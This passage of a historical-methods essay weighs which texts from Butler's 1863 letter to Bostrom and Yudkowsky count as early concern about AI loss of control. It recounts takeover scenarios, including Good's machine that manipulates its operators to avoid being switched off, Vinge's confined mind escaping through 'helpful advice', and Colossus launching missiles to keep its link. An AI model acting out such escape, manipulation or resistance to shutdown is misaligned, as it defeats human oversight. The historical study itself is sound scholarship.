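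Butler came somewhat closer to agency in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the narrator translates a treatise against machines called *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise observes that when one "travelling machine" warns another with a shrill sound, the warning works only through the driver's ears. It suggests that machines may one day hear for themselves and have a language as intricate as human speech. It says the danger lies in how quickly machines are changing, not in any existing machine, and doubts that it will ever be safe to trust their moral sense.

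All of this is still a prediction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in *Erewhon* never take control. The novel also doesn't determine how to classify the 1863 letter, which is the text in the test set.

Taylor, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, finds at least three authors between 1860 and 1880, including Butler, who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines and what they might mean for humanity. A fuller test set might therefore contain more borderline texts from those years, but even a text from 1880 would leave a 40-year gap before Čapek.

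### Whether satire and fiction can express concern

One objection to counting Butler is that he was joking. He wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the theory in *Erewhon*'s chapter on machines was "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but did not name the book he had in mind.

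Butler had a motive for stressing the absurdity, because reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin and he was anxious to deny it. He had also worked on the idea for nine years, expanding the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. In a 1901 preface he recalled a second article for the *Press*, which treated machines from a different point of view and eventually led him to a theory he considered sound and published in *Life and Habit*. So he took some of his thinking about machines seriously, but neither his letter to Darwin nor his prefaces suggest that he ever feared machines.

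The evidence on Čapek is more mixed. Jordan writes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had appalled Čapek. After the premiere he told the London *Saturday Review*: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." That sounds like a sincere worry about losing control of science. But according to an introduction to the play, also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". In his 1935 column he rejected "with outright horror" the thought that rebellion could awaken in a machine's cogwheels.

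The agency rule is best applied to what a text describes, whatever its author believed. Stepney (2019) treats the robots in *R.U.R.* as actual physical robots and sets aside whether they are metaphors. Read that way, the play describes a possible route to catastrophe in which people come to depend on artificial workers, arm them, let them outnumber humanity, and then change how some of them behave without telling anyone. Those events are in the plot even if Čapek cared more about what they revealed about people. Butler's satire also needed a plausible argument, and he told Darwin that he had counted on its plausibility to help it gain acceptance.

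This reply works if the historian wants to know when an idea first appeared in print, but it doesn't establish that anyone was worried, because the writer may have been joking even if the idea was plausible. Requiring sincerity as well as agency would exclude Butler and probably Čapek, so the earliest text in the test set that could pass would be Williamson's 1947 story.

### Personality and matters of degree

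The agency rule can judge machines in old texts by what they do, without asking whether they have an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities this way, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about consciousness. Its "agentic capabilities" include carrying out plans and achieving goals in spite of obstacles. By this standard, a robot that talks about its feelings is no more agentic than one that doesn't. Engineers may object that the rule rewards writers for giving machines a personality, since *R.U.R.* passes easily while Borning's study of real missile-warning computers fails, although those computers were far more dangerous than any robot of 1920. The objection would be very strong if agency meant having an inner life, but this standard doesn't require one.

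Fiction will still tend to pass more clearly than non-fiction, even when both writers have the same idea. A novelist or playwright usually has to show what a machine does, whereas a lecturer can predict in one sentence that machines will take control, as Turing did in 1951, without saying how much they would choose for themselves. Borning's paper would still fail, as it should under this rule. A historian who thinks it belongs in the record needs a rule about the scale of harm.

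Another difficulty is that agency comes in degrees. In *Erewhon*, the treatise's writer gives the example of a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. "He knows perfectly well what he wants and how to get it," he writes, and he asks who can draw a line between this and consciousness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, today's experts disagree about which capabilities, and how much of each, a system would need to cause loss of control.

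The phrase "in spite of obstacles" suggests a practical test for choice of means. If somebody blocks the machine's first course of action, does it find another way to the same end? Williamson's humanoids would, but a warning computer with a faulty chip would not. Butler's machines are hard to test because nobody in the letter tries to stop them. The potato would pass, at least as the treatise describes it, so the test can't be a complete definition of agency. The test is still more useful than asking whether a machine is "really" an agent, because a historian can usually answer it from the plot.

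The historian still has to choose the cut-off, and moving it changes which texts count. If the machine only had to run unattended, many of the texts on unreliable automation would qualify, as would Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend completely on a vast automatic machine that breaks down. If the machine had to choose its own goals, Williamson's story would not qualify.

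### What the rule keeps and drops

If the cut-off is whether the machine chooses its own means, the works by Čapek and Williamson qualify under both readings. So do some later texts in which machines work against the people in charge of them, such as Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Good's 1970 paper on how a machine could prevent people from switching it off. The rule excludes Forster's story, in which the machine causes harm by failing. It also excludes the engineering studies by Bainbridge, Perrow, Parnas, Borning, and Leveson and Turner, which the four published histories also leave out.

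The main uncertainty is whether Butler's letter meets this rule. If it does, the record starts in 1863 and, with Forster excluded, has a 57-year gap before Čapek. Otherwise, the record starts with Čapek in 1920, and its longest early gap is 27 years.

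## Rule 2: the machine outmatches its overseers

The superiority rule concerns whether the machine's overseers can still correct it, regardless of whether it has goals of its own. This differs from the agency rule, which concerns what the machine does.

### Why being outmatched might be the defining feature

Machines often go wrong, but hardly any of their faults become catastrophes, because somebody notices the fault, works out what is happening and stops it. When the failed chip that Borning described produced false missile warnings, officers saw that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors had detected nothing. Supporters of the superiority rule can argue that a fault becomes a catastrophe only when the people in charge can no longer notice, understand or stop it. Losing one of these abilities can be enough, as when an operator sees the problem but has only four seconds to respond.

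A machine with goals of its own is also much less dangerous if its overseers can outthink it. The rabbi who outwitted the golem of Chełm ended the danger, though he died doing so. On this view, whether a machine is pursuing a goal or repeating an error makes little practical difference if nobody can follow what it is doing.

### General and local superiority

A machine can outmatch its overseers in two ways. It has general superiority if it is better than they are at nearly every intellectual task, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would be. It has local superiority if it outmatches them only in the task they are supervising, because its work is too fast or too complicated for them to follow.

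A machine that outmatches people at only one task is in most respects less dangerous than one that is generally superior. People can still redesign it, cut its power or decide not to use it, whereas a generally superior machine might anticipate all of that. But people supervise a machine at a particular task, so an operator who can't keep up with a reactor's control computer gets no help from being better than the computer at other tasks.

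The local reading should count only advantages that prevent people from supervising the machine. Otherwise it would cover nearly everything, including a pocket calculator, which is faster than anyone who uses it but which nobody considers a threat. People can check a calculator's answer before they act on it, so its speed does no harm. If a machine with the same speed acts on its own answers, people may have no time to check them.

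This rule can be read strictly, as requiring the machine to be superior to its overseers in general, or leniently, as requiring only local superiority in the task they supervise. Every text that passes the strict reading also passes the lenient one, because a generally superior machine also outmatches its overseers in that task.

### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) made the fullest early case that outmatching people in a limited area is enough for a machine to cause disaster. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He began with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody hasn't put in. People inferred that they could always interfere with a machine, so they dismissed Butler's prediction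 that machines might take control.

Wiener answered with the example of machines that learn to play games. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chooses the move with the highest score. A learning machine periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and continues playing with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a machine could beat its programmer at checkers. The programmer still supplied the factors, but the machine's tactics and the detailed weighting of its strategy could surprise him. Wiener concluded that the makers of these machines do not have completely effective control over them.

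Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not do so as fast as the machine acts. Even a machine that is no more intelligent than people can "transcend man in the performance of tasks". Its makers may understand what it did only after it has finished, when criticism is too late to be useful. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he reacts.

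An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because people have to know when to use it. Wiener explained this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have healthy muscles but can't stand because they get no information about where their limbs are. A factory owner whose plant makes as many bottles as possible has a similar problem. He can halt production at any time, but he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have halted it six months earlier.

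The bottle factory's owner also gave it the wrong purpose, programming it for output when the owner wanted profit. Wiener applied the same reasoning to a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, since fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival. People can usually correct a badly chosen purpose once they see the results, but not when a machine acts quickly and irrevocably. Wiener therefore wanted them to be sure beforehand that the purpose was one they really desired.

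None of this requires general superiority, which Wiener didn't expect soon. He thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. He did warn that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines operated at a higher psychological level. But these remarks only describe a trend. His article therefore fails the general reading of the rule, although it passes the local one. This is a harsh result, since later researchers cite the article as a forerunner.

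### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, so he was the kind of programmer Wiener had in mind. He replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and gives out only what people have put in, except when it infrequently malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed believed either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

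Samuel's point about the will does not refute most of Wiener's argument. The bottle factory has no will, and the only intention behind it is its owner's. Making six months' worth of unsaleable bottles is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it follows correctly from the instruction to maximize output. Wiener had made a similar point in an earlier paper, which Samuel dated to 1952, writing that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. Samuel (1981), in draft comments on that paper, quoted the line and called its conclusion still valid. Both men thought the fault lies with people, but they disagreed about how reassuring that was.

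Samuel also conceded the point about speed. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him. Samuel said it used no technique beyond human knowledge, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He offered this as proof that the machine was not categorically superior to people. It is a good argument against general superiority, but it also fairly describes superiority at a particular task, because nobody can check years of analysis in a few seconds.

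The reply is a stronger objection to predictions that machines will outmatch people altogether. According to Burck, Samuel held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it is to simulate, so people would necessarily remain superior. He allowed one apparent exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one, which might act independently, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. His premise that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it seemed reasonable in 1964, but it looks much weaker now that they train systems whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

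Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his 1981 drafts he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Newspapers had covered both sides. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM experts promise that electronic brains offer no threat of taking over man's world. This coverage suggests that many people took Wiener to be predicting a takeover by machines with minds of their own, although he argued that part of his case least.

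Wiener put more of the blame on the overseers. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers would someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

Other people shared his worry about speed. Burck described an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler. They feared that military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally making the judgements would have no time to do so. They also thought a computer's neat, decisive answers would tempt people to stop judging for themselves. Burck found their case one-sided, because it rested on supposition and assumed people would take the worst possible course, but he accepted that it made a valid point. He reported that military and computer experts were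 already studying the problem of speed.

### Turing's prediction and Jones's novel

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, predicted that machines would become generally superior to humans, nine years before Wiener's article. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage.

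In Wiener's examples something always goes wrong, usually because people gave the machine a purpose they didn't really want and noticed too late. In Turing's talk, the machines gain control because they are better at thinking, and he doesn't mention any fault or misunderstood instruction. The talk therefore passes on both readings, but Samuel's objection also applies to it more strongly. A machine can be far cleverer than people without wanting to run anything, and Turing didn't explain why cleverness should lead to control.

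D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) connects the two. The American government hands its nuclear weapons to a computer because it is faster and calmer than any president, and its builders seal it off against interference. At first Colossus has only the local superiority that its designers wanted. It then discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. The two machines begin with elementary mathematics and soon go beyond anything their makers can follow. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until people restore it.

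The people in *Colossus* notice the danger almost at once and understand it fairly soon. They can't stop the machine because they deliberately gave up the means to do so. *Colossus* satisfies both readings of the rule, since by the end the machine outmatches its makers in science, strategy and surveillance. But most of the damage comes from the decision to give the missiles to a machine that was superior only in some areas and remove its off switch, which is close to what Wiener had warned against six years earlier.

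Čapek's robots are harder to classify than Colossus. They defeat their overseers in a war but don't outthink them, and after the revolt they have to beg the last surviving human to rediscover how to make more robots. The play therefore fails on the general reading. It passes on the local reading only if winning a war counts as outmatching people at a task they were supervising.

### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

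Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote about machines that are too complicated to follow, whatever their speed. A chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes what he called incomprehensible programs. These are large systems that teams of programmers build and patch over many years. By the time an organization depends on such a system, many of those programmers have left, and no individual or small group understands the whole.

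Weizenbaum argued that when nobody understands a system, people act on its decisions without being able to find out what rules produced them. They also dare not change it substantially, because doing so might break it beyond repair, so the system can only grow. He quoted Wiener's 1960 article, also in the test set, on how understanding of a machine may lag behind its operation, and said that what Wiener had described as a possibility had long since become reality.

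This may not be superiority at all. An incomprehensible payroll program isn't better than people at anything except payroll, and a tax code can also be too tangled for anyone to understand, though it has no intelligence. That is a sound reason to fail Weizenbaum on the general reading. He also strongly opposed handing human judgement over to computers, so he would not have welcomed being listed among those who predicted superhuman machines. He passes on the local reading, because people can't supervise a system they can't understand, and they have come to rely on it too heavily to switch it off.

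### Bainbridge's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens to human operators when engineers automate an industrial process. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew most of her examples from process plants and some from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) paraphrases this as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it.

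Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do the job may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and Bainbridge noted the concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

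An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Monitoring may be worse, although it looks easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. To keep operators attentive, managers may make them write down readings, but people can do this without taking in the numbers. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for each change until the trend is beyond control.

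Bainbridge's most serious irony is that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. This would be a problem even if operators never got bored or forgot anything. If the decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so the operator can't check them in real time. The operator can only judge more broadly whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the engineers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

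Bainbridge saw ways to improve the situation. Operators could practise on simulators or control the plant by hand for part of each shift. A computer could make its decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that was less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She added that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

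### Whether human-factors research enters the record

Bainbridge's paper belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. On the general reading, the superiority rule excludes it, because her computers regulate processes and she says that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. On the local reading, it is one of the clearest passes in the test set, because she shows how people lose the ability to notice, understand and stop a failure, and why the loss gets worse as the machine improves. Her argument applies to AI with little change. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong.

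Bainbridge's reasoning has much in common with Norbert Wiener's, but she does not cite him. A careless search by surname might suggest otherwise, because she cites a 1980 work by "Wiener and Curry". This is Earl L. Wiener, who wrote about flight-deck automation.

A historian might want to include Wiener and leave out Bainbridge, as two of the four published histories do, but the superiority rule can't easily separate them. If the rule requires general superiority, both texts fail, unless the historian gives Wiener's few remarks about intelligent slaves more weight than his stated view that the brain would long stay ahead at some level. If local superiority is enough, both pass, and so might other studies of operators who can't keep up with their machines. The two differ most clearly in the size of the harm, since Wiener worried about national survival and Bainbridge about keeping a plant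 under control.

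## Rule 3: the text is about machine intelligence

The intelligence rule counts a text only if machine intelligence is its explicit subject and the source of the danger. Wiener and Bainbridge both described machines that people couldn't supervise in time, but they differed on how intelligent such a machine has to be, which matters under this rule. Wiener worried most about machines that learn, while Bainbridge's argument applies to any controller that does its job better than the operator did, even one that follows a fixed procedure.

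### Why intelligence might be the defining feature

Most dangerous technologies do a limited number of things. A warhead explodes and a failed chip sends out wrong numbers, so people who have studied them know roughly what to guard against. Intelligence includes the ability to find new ways of doing things, so a machine more intelligent than its makers may find a way around every safeguard they thought of. Supporters of the rule can argue that this claim made the literature after 2008 a separate subject. Engineers had long studied accidents and novelists had long described revolts, but neither needed superior intelligence to explain the harm.

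Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live. If people have this control because they are more intelligent, they could lose it to a machine more intelligent than they are.

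### Three versions of the rule

"About machine intelligence" can mean at least three things:

- Name version: the text uses the term "artificial intelligence".
- Topic version: the text discusses machine intelligence under any name.
- Danger version: the text presents intelligence as what makes the machine dangerous.

The name version is the easiest to apply and gives the worst results. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, so no older text can pass, including Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control. The term also took time to spread, and Burck was still writing about "so-called artificial intelligence" in 1964. Yet Borning's paper on computer faults passes because it briefly mentions AI.

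The topic version solves the problem of dates but requires deciding what counts as intelligence. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) recalled suggesting that people would credit a machine with judgement when its designers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision. By that standard, Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs exercise judgement, although most people would say they are hard to understand because they are badly documented.

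A text can also discuss machine intelligence without finding any danger in it. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He considered the objection that the consequences of thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so people should hope that such machines are impossible. He thought this objection too weak to need refuting and suggested that people who held it needed consolation instead. He didn't explain what the dreadful consequences might be, so the paper fails the danger version. His remarks the following year about a "new danger", which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, meet it.

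Good's 1962 essay, which is not in the test set, is harder to classify. Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, at little extra cost, one with that of the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

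The problems Good foresaw were mostly side effects of success, such as overpopulation after the machines had eliminated disease. He also worried that rival machines might come into conflict, and wanted a single machine under United Nations control. But he thought that an American and a Russian machine would probably decide to merge, and welcomed this as a possible route to world government. Four years later, Jones made a similar merger the turning point of *Colossus*.

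| Text | Uses the term | Discusses machine intelligence | Presents intelligence as the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1950 | no | yes | no |
| Turing 1951 | no | yes | yes |
| Good 1962 | yes | yes | barely |
| Good 1965 | yes | yes | yes |
| Weizenbaum 1976 | yes | yes | no |
| Borning 1987 | yes | in passing | no |

Weizenbaum gave AI its own chapter, but the danger he saw came from the machines' limitations. He feared that people would hand decisions to computers that lacked human understanding.

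Only the danger version matches the rule as worded. One can apply it by asking whether the danger would remain if the machine were stupid. Borning's failed chip would be just as dangerous in a stupid machine, but the machines Turing described in 1951 could not take control by outthinking people if they were stupid.

### Good's three papers

Good wrote about the same machine several times, and his view of it changed. The earliest of his papers to pass the danger version is Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM. He reasoned that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines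 handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

Good's 1965 paper supplied the definition of an ultraintelligent machine that later writers quote. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. In a passage quoted by Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Machines would therefore remain at human-level intelligence only briefly before surpassing it.

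The 1965 paper raises the danger only in its condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. This implies that people would not work out how to do so by themselves. They would depend on the machine's own instructions, which is reassuring only if it is already on their side.

The blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* includes the next lines, where Good found it curious that people made this point so seldom outside science fiction. Vinge similarly wrote that very few people saw the change coming in the 1950s, that recognition spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that science-fiction writers may have felt its first concrete impact.

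These remarks are firsthand evidence that the early record was sparse. But neither man counted anything, and both were looking for ideas about superhuman intelligence. They were in effect applying the intelligence rule, so their impressions don't show how many people worried about automation in general.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) described how a machine might take over. Some people had suggested being ready to switch off its power. In the passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace the operators with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed. The early steps look like ordinary staffing advice, and only an intelligent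 machine could plan them as part of a takeover. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

Good also wanted somebody to start an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Vinge later complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", where "its" refers to the runaway in machine intelligence. That is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, which Vinge was quoting, but not of the papers from 1959 and 1970.

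### From Lukasiewicz to Bostrom

*The Ignorance Explosion* (Lukasiewicz, 1974) repeats Good's opening claim about human survival in a weaker form. Lukasiewicz wrote that survival "may" depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. He added that a merely intelligent person probably couldn't predict what such a machine would do. This small addition matters to the danger version because people can't fully prepare for a threat they can't predict.

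In an interview for Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin said he was fairly sure that machines with independent goals would arrive eventually, whatever people did, although somebody might find a way to postpone them. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than its owner as a slave. Wiener had remarked briefly on intelligence and subservience in 1960, and Fredkin made the conflict between them his main point. The interview is evidence that at least one person working in AI had thought about the danger.

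In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the threat at an earlier stage than Good had. He argued that machines only as clever as people could threaten humanity's existence, because they would already have "enormous advantages in competitive situations". He nevertheless thought people had very little choice about building them, because sooner or later an unstoppable virus would evolve or a major asteroid would hit the Earth, and a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving.

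In his 1993 essay, Vinge gives the fullest explanation of why safeguards might fail. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

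He thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous design. Because of the same competition, he thought a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which he expected to be different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome and thought there might be worse ones.

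Vinge's essay is an imperfect fit for the rule because its subject is superhuman intelligence in general. Two of his four routes to it, linking people closely with computers and improving the brain biologically, would make people more intelligent instead of creating a separate artificial mind. He considered such links a much easier route than AI. The essay still passes because he lists intelligent computers first and his arguments about confinement are about them.

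The date could also be earlier. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his own work, dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. Including that piece would give the test set a text on superhuman intelligence from the middle of the decade that engineering studies otherwise dominate.

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had helped found the year before to build advanced AI safely. Burden and colleagues report that, in the scenario he considered the default, the first AI able to improve itself beyond the human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The important questions were then whether it would use that power, and why. Good had written a sentence about giving machines the right aim, and Yudkowsky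 tried to design a system that would have it. His AI's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. He later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom describes a superintelligent system that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. All the danger comes from how well the machine pursues this trivial goal, since it is not malfunctioning and has no grudge against people. The paper passes the danger version more clearly than most texts in the test set, because a stupid machine with the same goal would make only a few paperclips.

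### How much of a text must concern AI

Good's 1965 paper is almost entirely about machine intelligence, but most of it has nothing to do with danger. According to its table of contents, the introduction and the section on the value of ultraintelligent machines take up about six of the roughly 50 pages before the appendix. Much of the rest is a theory of how brains and machines could represent meaning. The paper still meets this rule, because the rule is about the text's subject and the source of the danger it describes, not how much space the danger gets.

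This rule is harder to apply to texts that cover AI along with other subjects. Lukasiewicz wrote about a society too complex for people to understand, and the ultraintelligent machine was a side issue. Good's 1970 paper surveys computing and sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of which did not yet exist. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks discusses badly programmed superintelligence in a list that also covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids.

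*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American federal judge Richard Posner, has an even wider subject. It concentrates on asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism, and deals more briefly with the possible threat from superintelligent machines. The pages on machines would meet Rule 3 if Posner had published them separately.

A strict reading of the rule requires machine intelligence to be the text's main subject, and a lenient reading requires only a distinct passage about it. Lukasiewicz, Good's 1970 paper, Bostrom's 2002 paper and Posner pass only on the lenient reading. Excluding Good's paper is hard to defend, since no earlier text in the test set has a better argument for why an off switch might not work.

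Whether a text passes the strict reading also depends on how the compiler divides the material. Fredkin's interview passes because the test set lists it as a separate text. If the entry were the whole of McCorduck's book, Fredkin's warning would be a few pages in a history of AI, and the entry might fail. Posner's book would benefit as much from having its relevant part listed separately. For most purposes the lenient reading seems better, because the result depends on what somebody argued, regardless of what else is in the book.

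Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, raises a different problem. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Much of the essay is about robotics, so it easily passes a test of length. But Joy thought the three technologies were dangerous mainly because their products could copy themselves, which an engineered virus can do without any intelligence.

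Joy also used Moravec's argument that species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors, and the robots Joy had in mind would be superior in intelligence. A stupid robot that could copy itself would still be dangerous, though in a different way. Joy therefore passes only on the lenient reading, more because of the source of the danger he described than because of how much he wrote about AI.

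The choice of reading changes the result for two of the four 1970s texts in the test set. Good's 1970 paper and Lukasiewicz's pass only on the lenient reading. Fredkin's interview passes on both readings, and the fourth text passes on neither.

### Whether the rule assumes the later theory

One objection to the rule is that it uses the later field's own theory to identify its precursors. Researchers after 2008 believed that intelligence was the source of the danger, so they recognize as precursors the people who agreed with them.

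Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, for example, describes Williamson's 1947 story as a case of "perverse instantiation" and a 1977 novel as containing a "treacherous turn". Both terms come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was still unpublished when Muehlhauser compiled his timeline. They describe the plots reasonably well, but they make the two stories sound like early versions of a theory that neither novelist had.

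The objection has little force for Good, who described the explosion and the need to choose the machines' aims in 1959, in words a historian can report without adding a later theory. It's more serious for Butler, because a modern reader can easily turn his comparison of self-acting power with human intellect into a claim about machine intelligence. A sensible precaution is to pass a text only if its own words contain that claim, which makes Butler a borderline case at best.

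A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline similarly complained that leaving out people sceptical of the danger produced a "cherry picked set". Muehlhauser asked for examples of sceptical criticism from before 1993, and the commenter answered that people don't explicitly criticize an idea before it becomes popular, but just express other opinions.

Samuel is a counterexample because he criticized Wiener by name in 1960, but the complaint is still valid. Samuel wrote about whether intelligent machines are dangerous and concluded that they aren't, so he fails the danger version of the rule. Because that version excludes such dissent, a list of texts that pass it will always look like agreement.

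A historian could use the topic version to collect everything written on machine intelligence, including Turing's 1950 paper and Samuel's reply, and then count how many of those texts also pass the danger version. The collection would provide the total number of texts, which is missing from the forum's argument about what share of early writing dealt with risk.

### Prediction and concern

Another objection is that the rule counts enthusiasts as if they were worried. Moravec, for example, thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, expected them to surpass us, and believed that little of value need be lost when people faded away. He wrote that the machines "threaten our existence", which states the danger more plainly than anything in Good's 1965 paper, but he accepted the outcome. Calling him a precursor of concern about AI catastrophe seems wrong if concern means wanting to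 prevent it.

Writers can also be concerned about catastrophe without predicting it. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues at the Singularity Institute were certainly concerned, but in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) they declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, pointing out that there would be no reason to intervene if the outcome were already settled. A confident forecast of catastrophe is therefore a poor test of whether somebody was worried.

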